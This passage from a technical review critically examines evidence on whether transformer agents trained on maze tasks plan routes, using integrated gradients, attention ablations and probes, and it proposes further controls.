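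Experiments go beyond the proofs by testing what a network learns in training. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer network with linear attention on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment where an agent moves along a row of states. The layers shared one set of weights, and training could change all of these weights. The loss rewarded only good value estimates. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the construction for TD learning, even though the network could also have implemented another method, residual gradient. The researchers drew the same overall conclusion from experiments with softmax attention and with a pole-balancing task.

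TD learning did not emerge when either the transitions or the codes were the same in every task. In Fang and Rajan's grid, the codes change but the transitions never do, so training may do little to encourage TD updates. Their training trees vary in shape, so the tree is a more promising place to look for TD updates.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment with softmax attention and five random seeds. As expected, the learned weights were positive for the reward and the next state's value, and negative for the current state's value. This pattern appeared only after the network had begun to concentrate its attention on memories of the same state. However, they fixed some of the weights in advance and showed the weights from the point in training that best matched the construction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training can reach this solution than that it stays there.

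Liang and Lai trained their networks on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions. The learned weights matched the construction almost perfectly, and on 100 new tasks the networks earned about as much reward as the algorithms they were trained to imitate. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike its training tasks. But versions with softmax attention did not match those algorithms, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

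Mo and colleagues used similar tasks but far more of them, about 46 million for each network. The trained networks almost always favored the same action as ordinary Q-learning, and their weights had the predicted structure.

### How these networks differ from a maze agent

The trained networks solve different problems from the one that Fang and Rajan's agent solves:

| Study | Input besides the recorded steps | Output | Training target |
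|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Blaser and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | A queried state | The state's value under a fixed policy | The next reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state |
| Liang and Lai | The current value weights, and for actor-critic also the policy weights | Updated weights | One update by the teacher algorithm |
| Mo and colleagues | The current value weights and the codes of all possible next actions | Updated weights | One soft Q-learning update |
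| Fang and Rajan | A queried state | A move | The optimal move |

The networks for policy improvement produce updated weights, which a separate program uses to choose actions and collect new experience. The program then gives the network the result for another update. Learning a good policy takes many rounds of this loop, whereas a maze agent has to get from the record to a move in a single pass through its layers.

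The training targets also affect how surprising the results are. Liang and Lai trained their networks to reproduce an algorithm's updates, as did Mo and colleagues, so it is unsurprising that the networks learned the algorithm. Mo and colleagues also designed an attention mask that lets each memory read only its own set of next actions. The policy-evaluation experiments are better evidence that value learning can emerge without an algorithm to imitate, but those networks still have to output a value, whereas Fang and Rajan's network has to output only a move.

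The policy improvement tasks also depend less on distant rewards. They have nine states and a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward six steps away is worth only 0.016 times as much as an immediate one. Success in these tasks does not show that a network can spread useful values across a maze with 127 places.

Fang and Rajan's six-layer network could be used to test for this kind of learning in the tree. If their agent updates values layer by layer, the decoded values should reach further from the reward than they do with three layers, especially with uncorrelated codes. If the network only compares the current code with the goal's code, extra layers should make little difference.

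## Tracing which memories a decision uses

An agent without useful values for distant places could still reach them by searching for a route when the query arrives. Fang and Rajan predict that if an agent does this, its query token must retrieve information about the places between the agent and its goal.

They tested the prediction with two methods. Integrated gradients attributes a share of the agent's output to each memory. Attention ablation stops the query token from attending to chosen memories, to test whether the output depends on them.

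### How a shallow transformer could search

The search that is easiest to recognize follows one transition per layer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found it in a six-layer network that they had trained on 150,000 binary trees with 16 nodes each. The input listed a tree's edges, then a goal and the root, and the network had to output the nodes on the route from the root to the goal. It got the whole route right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. To choose the next node, it works backward:

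1. The first layer gathers the two nodes of each edge into one token. It also copies the goal into the last token, where the network makes its prediction.
2. In the second layer, the last token finds the edge that leads to the goal and copies the goal's parent.
3. Each further layer finds the parent of the node that the previous layer copied, until the chain reaches the current node.

Working backward avoids choices because a node in a tree has one parent but can have several children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise describes a task in which a network must find the path from goal to root and then reverse it to get the path from root to goal.

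Brinkmann and colleagues tested their account by replacing a layer's attention output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the layer passes on only that node's identity, the swap should not reduce performance. For routes of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

Each of Fang and Rajan's memory tokens already contains both ends of a transition, so their network could start working back from the goal in layer 1. Suppose the route runs through W, X and Y to the goal G, and the agent is at W. The query token would read the rewarded step from Y to G in layer 1, the step from X to Y in layer 2, and the step from W to X, which contains the move to make, in layer 3. Searching from both ends at once could cover six steps in three layers, but the network would have to track several branches at the agent's end.

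When the goal was more than five steps away, Brinkmann and colleagues' network had to join segments of the route. It also climbed the tree from other starting nodes, stored the resulting segments in tokens whose own content it did not need, such as commas, and merged overlapping segments at the last token. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activity of these storage tokens after layer 4 with activity from another tree. This had no effect on routes of up to four steps, little effect on five-step routes, and a large effect on longer ones.

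Merging can also be the main method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to report the order of objects after up to 100 rearrangements. A model that applied the rearrangements one at a time would need a layer for each. It could instead combine neighboring rearrangements into pairs, pairs into fours and fours into eights, because the grouping doesn't change the overall effect.

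To distinguish these methods, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a series and then restored the model's original activity for part of the series at one layer. If a model merges segments, the stretch they must restore to recover the original answer doubles in length with each layer. They found this pattern, and their probes' accuracy also rose roughly exponentially with depth. Some models combined merging with a shortcut that supplied part of the answer. None showed evidence of working step by step. The task is easier than a maze in one respect, because the rearrangements arrive in order and there are no branches to choose between.

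*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) found merging in a task with real branches. Networks received the edges of a directed graph, a start and a goal, and had to predict the next vertex on a path to the goal. Six-layer networks learned to do this almost perfectly when the training graphs made shortcuts useless. The token for each vertex holds a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets, which can double their size. The analysis identified this algorithm in trained networks but not in an untrained one.

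But such a search is hard to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each graph size, and the share that learned the task shrank toward zero as the graphs grew. Fang and Rajan's full tree has 127 places, and both of their mazes allow shortcuts, so there was little reason to expect their agents to learn a general search.

The number of layers alone does not set a firm limit on how many steps ahead a network can check. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs networks that check before each move whether the goal lies within a fixed number of steps. A network with k layers can check 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is two steps for three layers and nine for six. Other constructions may reach further. This one also lets every token attend to every other, which Fang and Rajan's causal mask prevents.

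These algorithms differ in what the query token has to read for itself:

| Search | Where most of the work happens | What the query token must read |
|---|---|---|
| One transition per layer | The query's stream | A transition on the route in every layer, including the middle ones |
| Joining segments | The memories, with the final join in the query's stream | A few memories that hold long segments |
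| Reachable sets for every place | The memories | The finished sets for a few places, such as the query's neighbors |

In the doubling scheme that Li and colleagues describe, the last of eight tokens attends to the token one position back in layer 1, two back in layer 2 and four back in layer 3. It never attends directly to the other four tokens, although its answer depends on all of them. Similarly, if a maze agent's goal is six steps away, then by layer 3 a memory of its current location could hold the first half of the route and a memory of the goal could hold the second half. The query token could then join the halves without attending to any memory from the middle of the route.

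Fang and Rajan cite Li and colleagues to support their prediction, and they are right that every such search needs information about the middle of the route. But this information may have spread beyond the memories that recorded it by the time the query token reads them. Their prediction is therefore sound for a search that goes step by step in the query's stream, but too strict for one that joins segments already prepared.

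### Giving each memory a share of the credit

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which divide a network's output among its inputs. A simpler approach uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. This approach fails when the output has leveled off. For example, a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that has a gradient of zero at x = 2, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

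Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

F is the output to be explained, i labels one input number, and the sum runs over m evenly spaced steps, numbered k = 1 to m. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1. With enough steps, the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

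If a search depends on every link in a route, credit should be spread across all of its links. Suppose an output is x₁ × x₂ × x₃, where each x is 1 if the agent has a record of one passage and 0 otherwise, so the output is 1 only when all three records are present. With a baseline of zeros, each record, including the middle one, gets a credit of 1/3.

Fang and Rajan applied the method to the network's output for the best action. Their baseline was the same record of exploration with the action removed from every memory. They used 20 steps, the low end of the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, and they also advise checking that the credits add up to the correct total. In the three-passage example, 20 steps give each record 0.36 instead of 0.33, so the total is about 8% too high. Fang and Rajan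 do not report this check, but an error of that size would hardly change which memories stand out.

In the tree, with 800 recorded steps, transitions near the agent's current place and near the goal received high credit, and those in between received little or none. This pattern appeared both in individual maps and in averages over 50 mazes, and the grid gave a similar result. The pattern also appeared in trees with uncorrelated codes and in a six-layer network. The six-layer result matters because a deeper network could run more steps of a search, but the published checks of these two variants include only attribution, not the ablations described below.

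Fang and Rajan predict from this pattern that animals deciding where to go should mostly recall experiences near their current location and their goal. They cite hippocampal recordings in support. The title of one cited paper, Pfeiffer and Foster's "Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals", suggests that animals also recall what lies in between.

### What removing the actions can detect

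The baseline makes the maps much weaker evidence against search than they appear. The formula multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any number that is the same in the input and the baseline. A memory token in the grid consists of 26 numbers: ten for the current place, five for the action, ten for the next place and one for the reward. One of the five action numbers is 1 and the others are 0. Removing the action changes only the 1, so under the standard formula all of a memory's credit comes from that number. The numbers for the two places and the reward get no credit, however much the network relies on them.

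A search needs the places far more than the actions. Take the first chapter's small maze, with one memory of going left from A to B and another of going from B to D and finding food there. A planner at A could work backward in the following way:

1. It finds the memory with the food, which shows that B leads to D.
2. It finds a memory that ends at B, which shows that A leads to B.
3. It outputs the action in that second memory, which is "left".

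If we remove the action from the memory of B to D, the planner still goes left, because the memory still shows that B leads to D. If we remove the action from the memory of A to B, the planner no longer has the action that reaches B. The memory of A to B therefore gets all the credit, even though the choice depends on both memories. On a longer route, only the memory at the agent's current location would get credit. Such a planner would produce a map with nothing in the middle, which Fang and Rajan take as evidence against planning.

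This simple planner would also ignore the actions recorded close to the goal, so its map would show no credit there. The credit found near the goal therefore shows that the network uses those actions. The maps are also evidence that the network doesn't add up the recorded moves between its current place and the goal, since each move on the way would then contribute to the answer. This evidence is only moderate, because a record that covers the same ground several times would divide the credit among many memories.

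The most direct remedy is to repeat the analysis with baselines that remove other information. An experimenter could blank out whole memories, remove only the codes of the places, or replace the next place with one from a different maze, which would break a link in the route. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that every baseline relies on assumptions about what it means for information to be missing, so agreement between several baselines would be more convincing than a result from one. If the analysis still gave little credit to the middle when whole memories were blanked out, the case against search would be much stronger. Integrated gradients accounts for every path from an input to the output, so it would also detect information that reached the query token through other memories.

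Even with a good baseline, the network receives memories in which every action is only partly present on the way from the baseline to the real input. Such inputs never occurred in training, and the network's gradients there may have little to do with how it normally works. Experimenters can avoid these inputs by comparing two complete, realistic records, as Li and colleagues did with their altered series. In a tree, the two records could differ in a connection halfway along the route, so that the goal lies behind the agent's left exit in one and its right exit in the other.

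### Blocking the query from a place

The second test intervenes in the network instead of measuring gradients. For each place on the route from the agent to the goal, Fang and Rajan did the following:

1. They ran the network normally and recorded its cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability of the best action.
2. They chose one layer and blocked the query token's attention to every memory that involved the place, whether the recorded step started there or ended there. The softmax then divided all of the query's attention among the remaining memories.
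3. They ran the network again with the same query and recorded the change in the loss.
4. They repeated this for each layer and averaged the results over 50 mazes.

As an invented example of what such changes mean, suppose the network gives the best action a probability of 0.95 before the block.

| Probability after the block (invented) | Change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 |
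| 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 |

At 0.25, an agent with four actions does no better than chance. An average can hide such failures, though. If the block lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.05 in one maze out of 50 and changed nothing in the others, the average loss would rise by 0.06. It would rise by about as much if the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.90 in every maze. A small average increase could therefore mean a slight dependence in every maze or a strong one in a few, and the distribution of individual results would show which.

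In both mazes, blocking memories from the middle of the route barely changed the loss. The method can detect when a decision depends on a memory, because in the grid the loss rose when Fang and Rajan blocked memories near the query or the goal in layer 2 (the next chapter explains why).

This test avoids the problem with the baseline because it removes a memory's whole contribution to the query token in that layer, including the codes of the places and any information the memory has picked up from others. It is also a demanding test for a search that follows one transition per layer. In the example with W, X, Y and G, the query token must read the step from X to Y in layer 2, because the search needs layer 3 for the final step. When the route is as long as the search can handle, no layer is free to make up for a blocked one, so the choice should fail.

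The result is less surprising on longer routes, where such a search could not have reached the goal anyway. Something else must produce the correct choices there, and the ablation is consistent with several possibilities.

### Ways around a blocked memory

If the query token can also read a memory in layer 1 or layer 3, blocking it in layer 2 may do little harm even though the network uses that memory. Searches that join segments are more likely to have such alternatives than those that follow one transition per layer. To rule out these alternatives, researchers who study language models often block several layers at once. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocks windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J to find where information about a fact reaches the last token. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses windows of four layers and also blocks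 all layers together. A three-layer network has only seven combinations of layers to block, so an experimenter could try them all.

Blocking one place also leaves the memories of neighboring places readable. Suppose the agent is six steps from the goal and the experimenter blocks the third place along the route. The query token can still read memories of the second and fourth places, which by layer 2 may contain information about the third place taken from other memories. A full tree has 126 passages, so an 800-step record covers each about six times on average, giving many opportunities for this transfer. A stronger test would block every place between the agent and the goal at once.

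In the grid, even a perfect planner could pass the test by taking another route. When the goal is three columns and two rows away, blocking any single place in between leaves at least four of the ten shortest routes open. A planner that knows the grid's layout will still find a best move, so the null result there is weak evidence against planning. Blocking all the places in between would help here too, as would using a maze with only one route to the goal.

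The tree has no such detours, so its null result is more informative. However, a network that goes to the parent by default will be right at most places even if it cannot access memories from the middle of the route, so averages that include many queries from those places would underestimate how much the network needs those memories. Results for queries on the left-right path, where this default fails, would be the most useful.

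For the grid, Fang and Rajan defined the route as the places the agent would visit on its way to the goal, and they kept only runs in which it got there. This gives them a definite route to test and leaves out wrong choices, which reveal little about the memories a correct choice needs. But it could bias the sample, because if the network sometimes searches and often gets the route wrong, most of those searches will be excluded. An experimenter could instead choose a shortest route from the layout of the maze, include every query, and report successful and failed runs separately.

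Blocking a memory can also fail to reveal that a decision depends on it when the network conveys information by giving that memory almost no attention, because there is little attention to remove. Saparov and colleagues found layers in which a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and that exception carried the information. To find important connections, they therefore tried both setting an attention weight to zero and raising it to the largest weight in its row. The same could be done for each memory in a maze.

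Blocking also shifts attention to the remaining memories, which disturbs the network in ways unrelated to the chosen place. This matters more for the positive results near the query and the goal than for the null result. *Deneb-Vritra* addresses this by blocking other kinds of connections in the same layers. For a maze, a suitable comparison would be to block the same number of memories from places off the route.

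The most important limitation, raised in the first chapter, is that Fang and Rajan blocked only the query token's attention, so the memory tokens could still have computed all or part of a route among themselves. Saparov and colleagues' networks do most of their searching in the tokens that describe the graph, and blocking only the final token's attention to the middle of the route could miss much of that work. Brinkmann and colleagues' network even stored some segments of the route in commas, and an experimenter who selected tokens by the nodes they mention would never block those.

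One way to check for this is to delete the middle memories from the record, so that no token can use them. If deletion harms the agent's choices but blocking the query token's access to those memories in all layers does not, the information must have reached the query token through other memories. As a control, the experimenter should delete the same number of memories from elsewhere in the maze, because a shorter record may make the agent's map less accurate. Uncorrelated codes would also help, since the agent could otherwise make up for the deleted memories by using similarities between the codes of different places.

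The restoration method that Li and colleagues used could then show when the information moves. The experimenter would run the network on the record with the altered connection and restore the original activity of the middle memories at one layer. If restoring it before layer 1 brings back the original choice but restoring it before layer 3 does not, the information has left those memories by layer 3. Blocking other memories from attending to the middle ones, one layer at a time, would show where it went.

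Until someone runs these controls, we can conclude only that Fang and Rajan found no sign that the query token searches for a path by reading the memories along it. Most of the evidence comes from the ablation in the tree, which counts mainly against a search that follows one transition per layer. Neither method rules out that the model computes paths at the memory tokens before the query arrives. A later chapter considers whether this would be planning.

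## Reconstructing the strategy in each maze

Fang and Rajan's agents reach distant rewards, but probes find useful values only near the goal, and blocking memories from the middle of the route barely affects the agents' choices. The agents must therefore be using some other strategy, and Fang and Rajan propose a different one for each maze. In the grid, the agent works out the direction of the goal and moves that way. In the tree, it marks the memories that lie on the way to the reward and looks up its next move in them.

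Each proposal is a sequence of steps, and some steps have much better evidence than others. A step is *shown by intervention* if blocking part of the network has the effect expected from that step, and *supported by decoding* if a probe can read the relevant quantity from the network's activity. It is *conjectured* if it only fits the other findings. Fang and Rajan also hedge parts of both proposals with words such as "possibly" and "likely".

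### A heading in the grid

Number the columns of the grid from 0 to 4, left to right, and the rows from 0 to 4, bottom to top. The agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 2), so the goal is three columns to the right and one row up. The heading is the angle of the straight line from the agent to the goal:

θ = arctan2(1, 3) ≈ 18°

The function arctan2 takes the vertical and horizontal differences separately, so it can distinguish a goal up and to the right from one down and to the left. The simplest way to turn this angle into a move is to score each move by how far it moves the agent along the heading. Right scores cos θ = 0.95, up scores sin θ = 0.32, left scores −0.95 and down scores −0.32, so the agent goes right.

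At (2, 1) the heading is 27°, and the agent goes right again. At (3, 1) the heading is 45°, so right and up tie. Whichever the agent takes first, it reaches the goal in two more moves. It takes a shortest route of four moves without considering any position before reaching it.

| Step | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The memories exchange information to work out where places are | Recorded moves connect (1, 1) with (4, 2) | Conjectured, from attention patterns |
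| Places have positions in a plane that all grids share | The agent is at (1, 1) and the goal at (4, 2) | Supported by decoding |
| The query token reads memories near its own place and near the goal in layer 2 | It retrieves both positions | Retrieval shown by intervention; its content conjectured |
| The query token holds the heading | 18° | Supported by decoding |
| The heading determines the move | Right | Conjectured |

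By layer 2, linear probes could decode the coordinates of the queried place with an error below 1, the distance between neighboring places. Always guessing the middle of the grid would give an average error of 1.2 per coordinate, or 1.9 in straight-line distance. The decoded positions are therefore informative but can be rough. Errors matter most right beside the goal, where misplacing the agent by one square could turn its heading by 45° or put the agent on the goal itself. Since the agent earns close to the maximum return, either the network represents positions more precisely than these probes can decode, or it handles nearby goals another way, such as by finding a memory that contains both places.

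By layer 2, a probe could also read the heading. This result is more specific than the one for position, because the heading depends on where the goal is as well as where the agent is. But in a small grid, a probe could partly predict the heading from position alone, since an agent at the left edge usually has its goal to the right. Position alone could also partly explain the agent's choices. If every combination of position and goal is equally common, an agent that ignores the goal and always moves toward the middle (and picks any move once there) will choose a best move 75% of the time.

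The network's map is more elaborate than the agent needs to find a heading. A heading depends only on the difference between two positions, so each grid could have its own map, rotated or shifted in any way. Instead, the network has similar activity at matching locations in different grids. This may be because knowing its absolute position would help the agent before it has found the reward, when moving toward the middle is a good guess.

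### How the query token gets the heading

Fang and Rajan could also read positions and headings from the memory tokens. The query token could therefore get its heading either by retrieving its own position and the goal's position and combining them, or by copying a heading already stored in a memory of its current place.

The causal mask prevents a memory from attending to later ones, so a memory recorded before the agent found the reward cannot contain the heading to it. If the agent last visited a place before finding the reward, the query token cannot copy that heading from the memories of that place. In the grid, Fang and Rajan found that the agent does equally well at places it saw before finding the reward and places it saw only afterward. Copying from the current place's memories is therefore unlikely to be the only method, although the places seen before the reward can include some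 that the agent later revisited.

We would also expect equal performance from an agent that uses the direction of the goal, because that direction does not depend on the order in which the agent visited places.

The attention ablations suggest that the query token does at least some of the combining itself. When Fang and Rajan blocked the query token from attending to memories near its own place or near the goal in layer 2, the loss rose. The heading account explains why these memories matter and why they matter in that layer. The codes are new in each grid, so the query token must use the memories to locate both its own place and the goal, the two ends of the line. In layer 1, the memories have not yet exchanged any information, so their positions are not yet available. By layer 3, the query token already holds the heading and depends less on the memories.

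However, this intervention shows which memories the network depends on, but not what information it retrieves from them. A search that joins prepared segments of a route could depend on the same memories. In the grid, the decoded positions and headings favor the simpler explanation, but they don't establish what the query token retrieves.

The size of the damage is also hard to interpret. An agent that lost all information about the goal could still choose well in many places by moving toward the middle, so the loss could rise only modestly even if the agent depends completely on its memories of the goal. It would help to measure the damage only where moving toward the middle is wrong, for example when the agent and the goal are both on the left edge.

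An experimenter could test whether the query token combines two positions or copies finished headings by blocking its access to the goal's memories in every layer and comparing the harm at different places. If the query token copies finished headings, the block should do little harm at places the agent visited after finding the reward and much more at places it visited only before then. If it always combines two positions, the harm should be similar in both groups.

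The memory tokens attend mainly to memories of nearby places in early layers and to more distant ones in later layers. This pattern is consistent with the agent first working out how nearby places are positioned relative to each other, then extending this map to the whole grid. But attention weights show only which memories a token draws on, and the information it takes could be a position, the reward or something that doesn't affect the choice. Blocking long-range attention among the memories would test this directly. If that attention builds the map, the decoded positions should become less accurate and the agent's choices worse, especially when the goal is far away.

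Related representations have appeared in other agents. *One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas* (2021) describes a meta-RL agent that approximately represented its coordinates and the distance and direction to its goal. These representations stayed partly the same when the cue for a location changed. Some of the agent's units became steadily more active as it approached the goal. The agent did not learn a general map that it could transfer to new problems, so an agent can learn something like a heading without learning such a map.

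In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent on 10-by-10 mazes with obstacles. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. In PCA plots, its activity formed rings on which neighboring points had similar directions. Distance to the goal sometimes determined where a point lay between the ring's inner and outer edges. When Li and Liu disturbed the dimensions of activity most closely related to the agent's paths, the paths became twice as long and the success rate fell by half. This shows that the agent needs those dimensions, but they could encode much besides direction. To test whether the agent uses the encoded heading, an experiment would have to show that changing it turns the agent in a predicted direction, not just that the agent performs worse.

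### Whether the heading is really an angle

In an open grid, the best moves depend only on whether the goal is to the left, to the right or in the same column, and whether it is above, below or in the same row. This gives eight cases, excluding the one where the agent is already at the goal. For example, the best moves are right and up whether the goal is at 18° or 72°. The network could therefore store one of eight directions instead of one of the 48 possible angles between places in the grid.

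The network could even store only its chosen move. If headings were spread evenly around the circle and the network stored only the nearest of the four moves, a probe could still guess the heading with an average error of 22.5°. Decoding the angle is therefore evidence that the network stores a finer heading only if the probe's error is well below 22.5°. Probing layer 2, before the output, makes it less likely that the probe is picking up the finished choice, but the network could already have selected a move by that layer.

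Several language models represent the seven days of the week in order around a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that "very early" shifts a day's representation toward the previous day and "very late" shifts it toward the next, which suggests that the angle around the circle might represent continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by moving a model's activity around the circle in equal steps. In an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving along the circle hardly affected the predicted hour, but moving the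 same distance in a direction computed from the difference between early and late times changed it by one to two hours. The circle contained information about the hour, but the model used a different representation of it.

Steps in a maze agent's output would not be enough to show that its heading is discrete, because even an agent with a continuous heading must choose among four moves, so its choice has to change abruptly somewhere. Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response when they intervened close to the output, so the layer matters. An experimenter could turn the maze agent's heading after layer 2 and measure how the decoded angle and the move probabilities change by layer 3. The experimenter could also check which angles occur without intervention. If the network's activity is the same for goals at 18° and 72°, apart from the information about position, the network represents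 a few directions rather than a continuous angle.

### Marked memories in the tree

A straight-line direction does not help in the tree, because the only route between two branches can lead up through the root. In the proposed strategy, the agent goes to the parent by default, which is the best action in most places. If the agent is on the left-right path, where the best action is to enter a child, it reads the correct child from a marked memory.

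A small tree shows what the memories need to contain. The root R has a left child A and a right child B. A has a left child C and a right child D, and D holds the reward. The left-right path therefore consists of R, where the agent should go left, and A, where it should go right. The agent has explored the tree in one continuous walk. The marks below could be in place by the time the agent has processed its memories.

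| Memory | Recorded move | Marked as on the path? | Action from the upper place to the lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R to A, left | No, recorded before the reward | Left |
| 2 | A to C, left | No | Left |
| 3 | C to A, parent | No | Left |
| 4 | A to D, right, reward | Yes | Right |
| 5 | D to A, parent | Yes | Right |
| 6 | A to R, parent | Yes | Left |
| 7 | R to B, right | No | Right |
| 8 | B to R, parent | No | Right |

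Suppose the query is R, which is on the path. Memories 1, 6, 7 and 8 involve R, but only memory 6 has a mark. That memory records the action "parent", which goes from A up to R. The agent needs the inverse action, so it goes left from R to A.

If the query is B instead, only memories 7 and 8 involve it, and neither is marked, so the agent follows the default and goes to B's parent, R. From there it can use memory 6 to enter the correct half of the tree.

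At A, the agent has to go right, using memory 4 or 5, in which A is the upper place. Memory 6 has a mark and involves A, but A is the lower place in it, and its action is the one for R. The network must therefore distinguish the two ends of each passage as well as detect the mark.

The example also suggests why the network would represent inverse actions. Memory 1 records the action that the agent needs at R, but the agent took that action before finding the reward, and the causal mask keeps later information about the reward out of memory 1. Memory 6 comes later, so it can get the reward's location (below A) from memory 4 or 5, and the action that leads from R to A ("left") from memory 1. An agent that climbs back up after finding the reward thus leaves a series of memories, each of which can attend to the ones below it on the path. This explanation follows from the mask and the proposed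 strategy, and no experiment has yet tested it.

| Step | When the query is R | When the query is B | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memories mark the path by working back from the reward | Memory 6 gets a mark | Memories 7 and 8 get none | Conjectured |
| The memories hold the mark and the inverse action | On the path, left | Off the path | Supported by decoding |
| In the last layer, the query token needs only memories of its own state | 1, 6, 7 and 8 | 7 and 8 | Shown by intervention |
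| Without a mark, the agent goes to the parent | Does not apply | Parent | Conjectured; behavior without a reward fits it |
| A mark replaces the default with the inverse action | Left | Does not apply | Conjectured; the sufficiency tests fit it |

### Evidence for the default and the lookup

When the record contains no reward, the agent tends to choose the parent. Fang and Rajan treat this as a sign of the default, and it shows that the network has this preference before the reward's location appears in the record.

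However, a network that searched whenever it had the goal's location would also prefer the parent action when it didn't. If the reward is equally likely to be at any bottom node of the full tree, the probability that it lies beneath a given place k steps below the root is 1/2ᵏ. Before any exploration, the parent is therefore the best action with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 50% just below the root and 97% at five steps. Training on the correct actions favors these probabilities regardless of how the network acts after finding the reward. The bias is good evidence that the agent has a default available, but weaker evidence that it still relies on that default after finding the reward. A more revealing test would keep the reward in the record, remove the marks, and check whether the agent returns to the parent action.

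The evidence for the lookup is better because it comes from an intervention. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter lets a token attend only to chosen other tokens and checks whether these are enough. Fang and Rajan found that in the last layer, the query token needs to attend only to the memories of its own state, not to the memory of the reward or any memory from farther along the route.

This result is stronger than blocking one place at a time, because it removes direct access to all the other places at once. But it applies only to the last layer. In layers 1 and 2, the query token could have collected information from anywhere in the maze and kept it in its own stream. Restricting the token to memories of its own state in every layer would rule this out. If the agent still entered the correct child, those memories would have to contain the answer.

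To support the same account, Fang and Rajan also report three tests that restrict the query token's attention further. The memories of a single place have different roles. Some record the agent entering a child, some record it returning from a child, and others connect the place to its parent. If the agent succeeds with only a few of these memories, we can therefore locate the answer more precisely than if it succeeds with all of them. In the example, if the agent uses this strategy, memory 6 alone should be enough at R, but memories 7 and 8 should not be.

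Like the ablations, these tests need separate results for places on and off the left-right path. The default is correct at most places, so an average over all places would make almost any set of memories look sufficient.

Restricting attention, like blocking, gives the remaining memories more weight than usual. A sufficiency test therefore shows that a memory can supply the answer, but removing only that memory shows more clearly how much it normally contributes.

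### How the marks reach the memories

Probes could decode from the memory tokens both whether a memory was on the left-right path and what its inverse action was, which is the information the lookup needs.

Each probe needs to be compared with a high baseline. The path has few places, so a probe that always answered "not on the path" would be right for about 95% of the places in the full tree. For inverse actions, a probe can infer from the recorded action that the inverse of any move down is "parent", but the inverse of a move up could be either child. If the memories contain equal numbers of moves in both directions, a probe that gets the downward moves right and guesses between the two children for upward moves will reach 75%. Reading the correct child from upward moves would be much better evidence that memories have combined information, since an upward move does not itself record which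 child the agent came from. The similarity of codes might help identify the child, but tests with uncorrelated codes would remove that clue.

The marks become readable first for memories near the goal and far from it, and later for those in between. It is easy to explain why they appear early near the goal, because these memories need only a short connection to the reward.

The early marks far from the goal are more surprising, because they would appear last if the network worked back from the reward one passage at a time. The network may also build a segment at the other end of the path and later join the two. Alternatively, places near the root may be easier to classify. The root is always on the path to a reward at the bottom, and each of its children is on it half the time, whereas a place five steps down is on it only 1 time in 32. The network also roughly separates the two halves of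 the tree, which may be enough to tell which of the root's children leads to the reward. In the middle of the path, rough location no longer identifies the path, and the reward is still many passages away.

The order in which marks appear therefore supports a process that spreads information through the memories, but does not establish a backward chain from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues have stronger evidence for such a process in their path-finding network, because replacing its stored pieces of a route seriously hurt performance only on routes long enough to need them. A linear probe also identified the connections in these pieces with an F1 score (which balances missed connections against false ones) of 93%.

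Near the end of its processing, the same network also raised the probability of any child that was not a dead end, a default that helped when the search could not reach the answer. One network can therefore use both search and a default, so evidence of a default in Fang and Rajan's agent does not rule out search in the memories behind it. The next chapter discusses whether marking a path in advance should count as planning.

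The causal mask allows a simple test of how marks form. An experimenter could compare a record that ends when the agent finds the reward with one in which the agent then climbs back to the root. In the short record, every memory of the root comes before the reward, so it can hold a correct mark only by chance. If the agent depends on marked memories, it should do worse with the short record at the root and other high places on the path, although both records contain the complete route. A third record, in which the agent makes the same number of extra moves near the reward without climbing back, would separate the effect of the marks from the effect of more experience.

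### Editing a heading or a mark

The main gap in both accounts is that Fang and Rajan do not report changing a decoded heading or mark and checking the agent's next move. Blocking attention shows where information has to come from, and probes show what a token contains, but neither shows that the decoded quantity causes the agent's choice.

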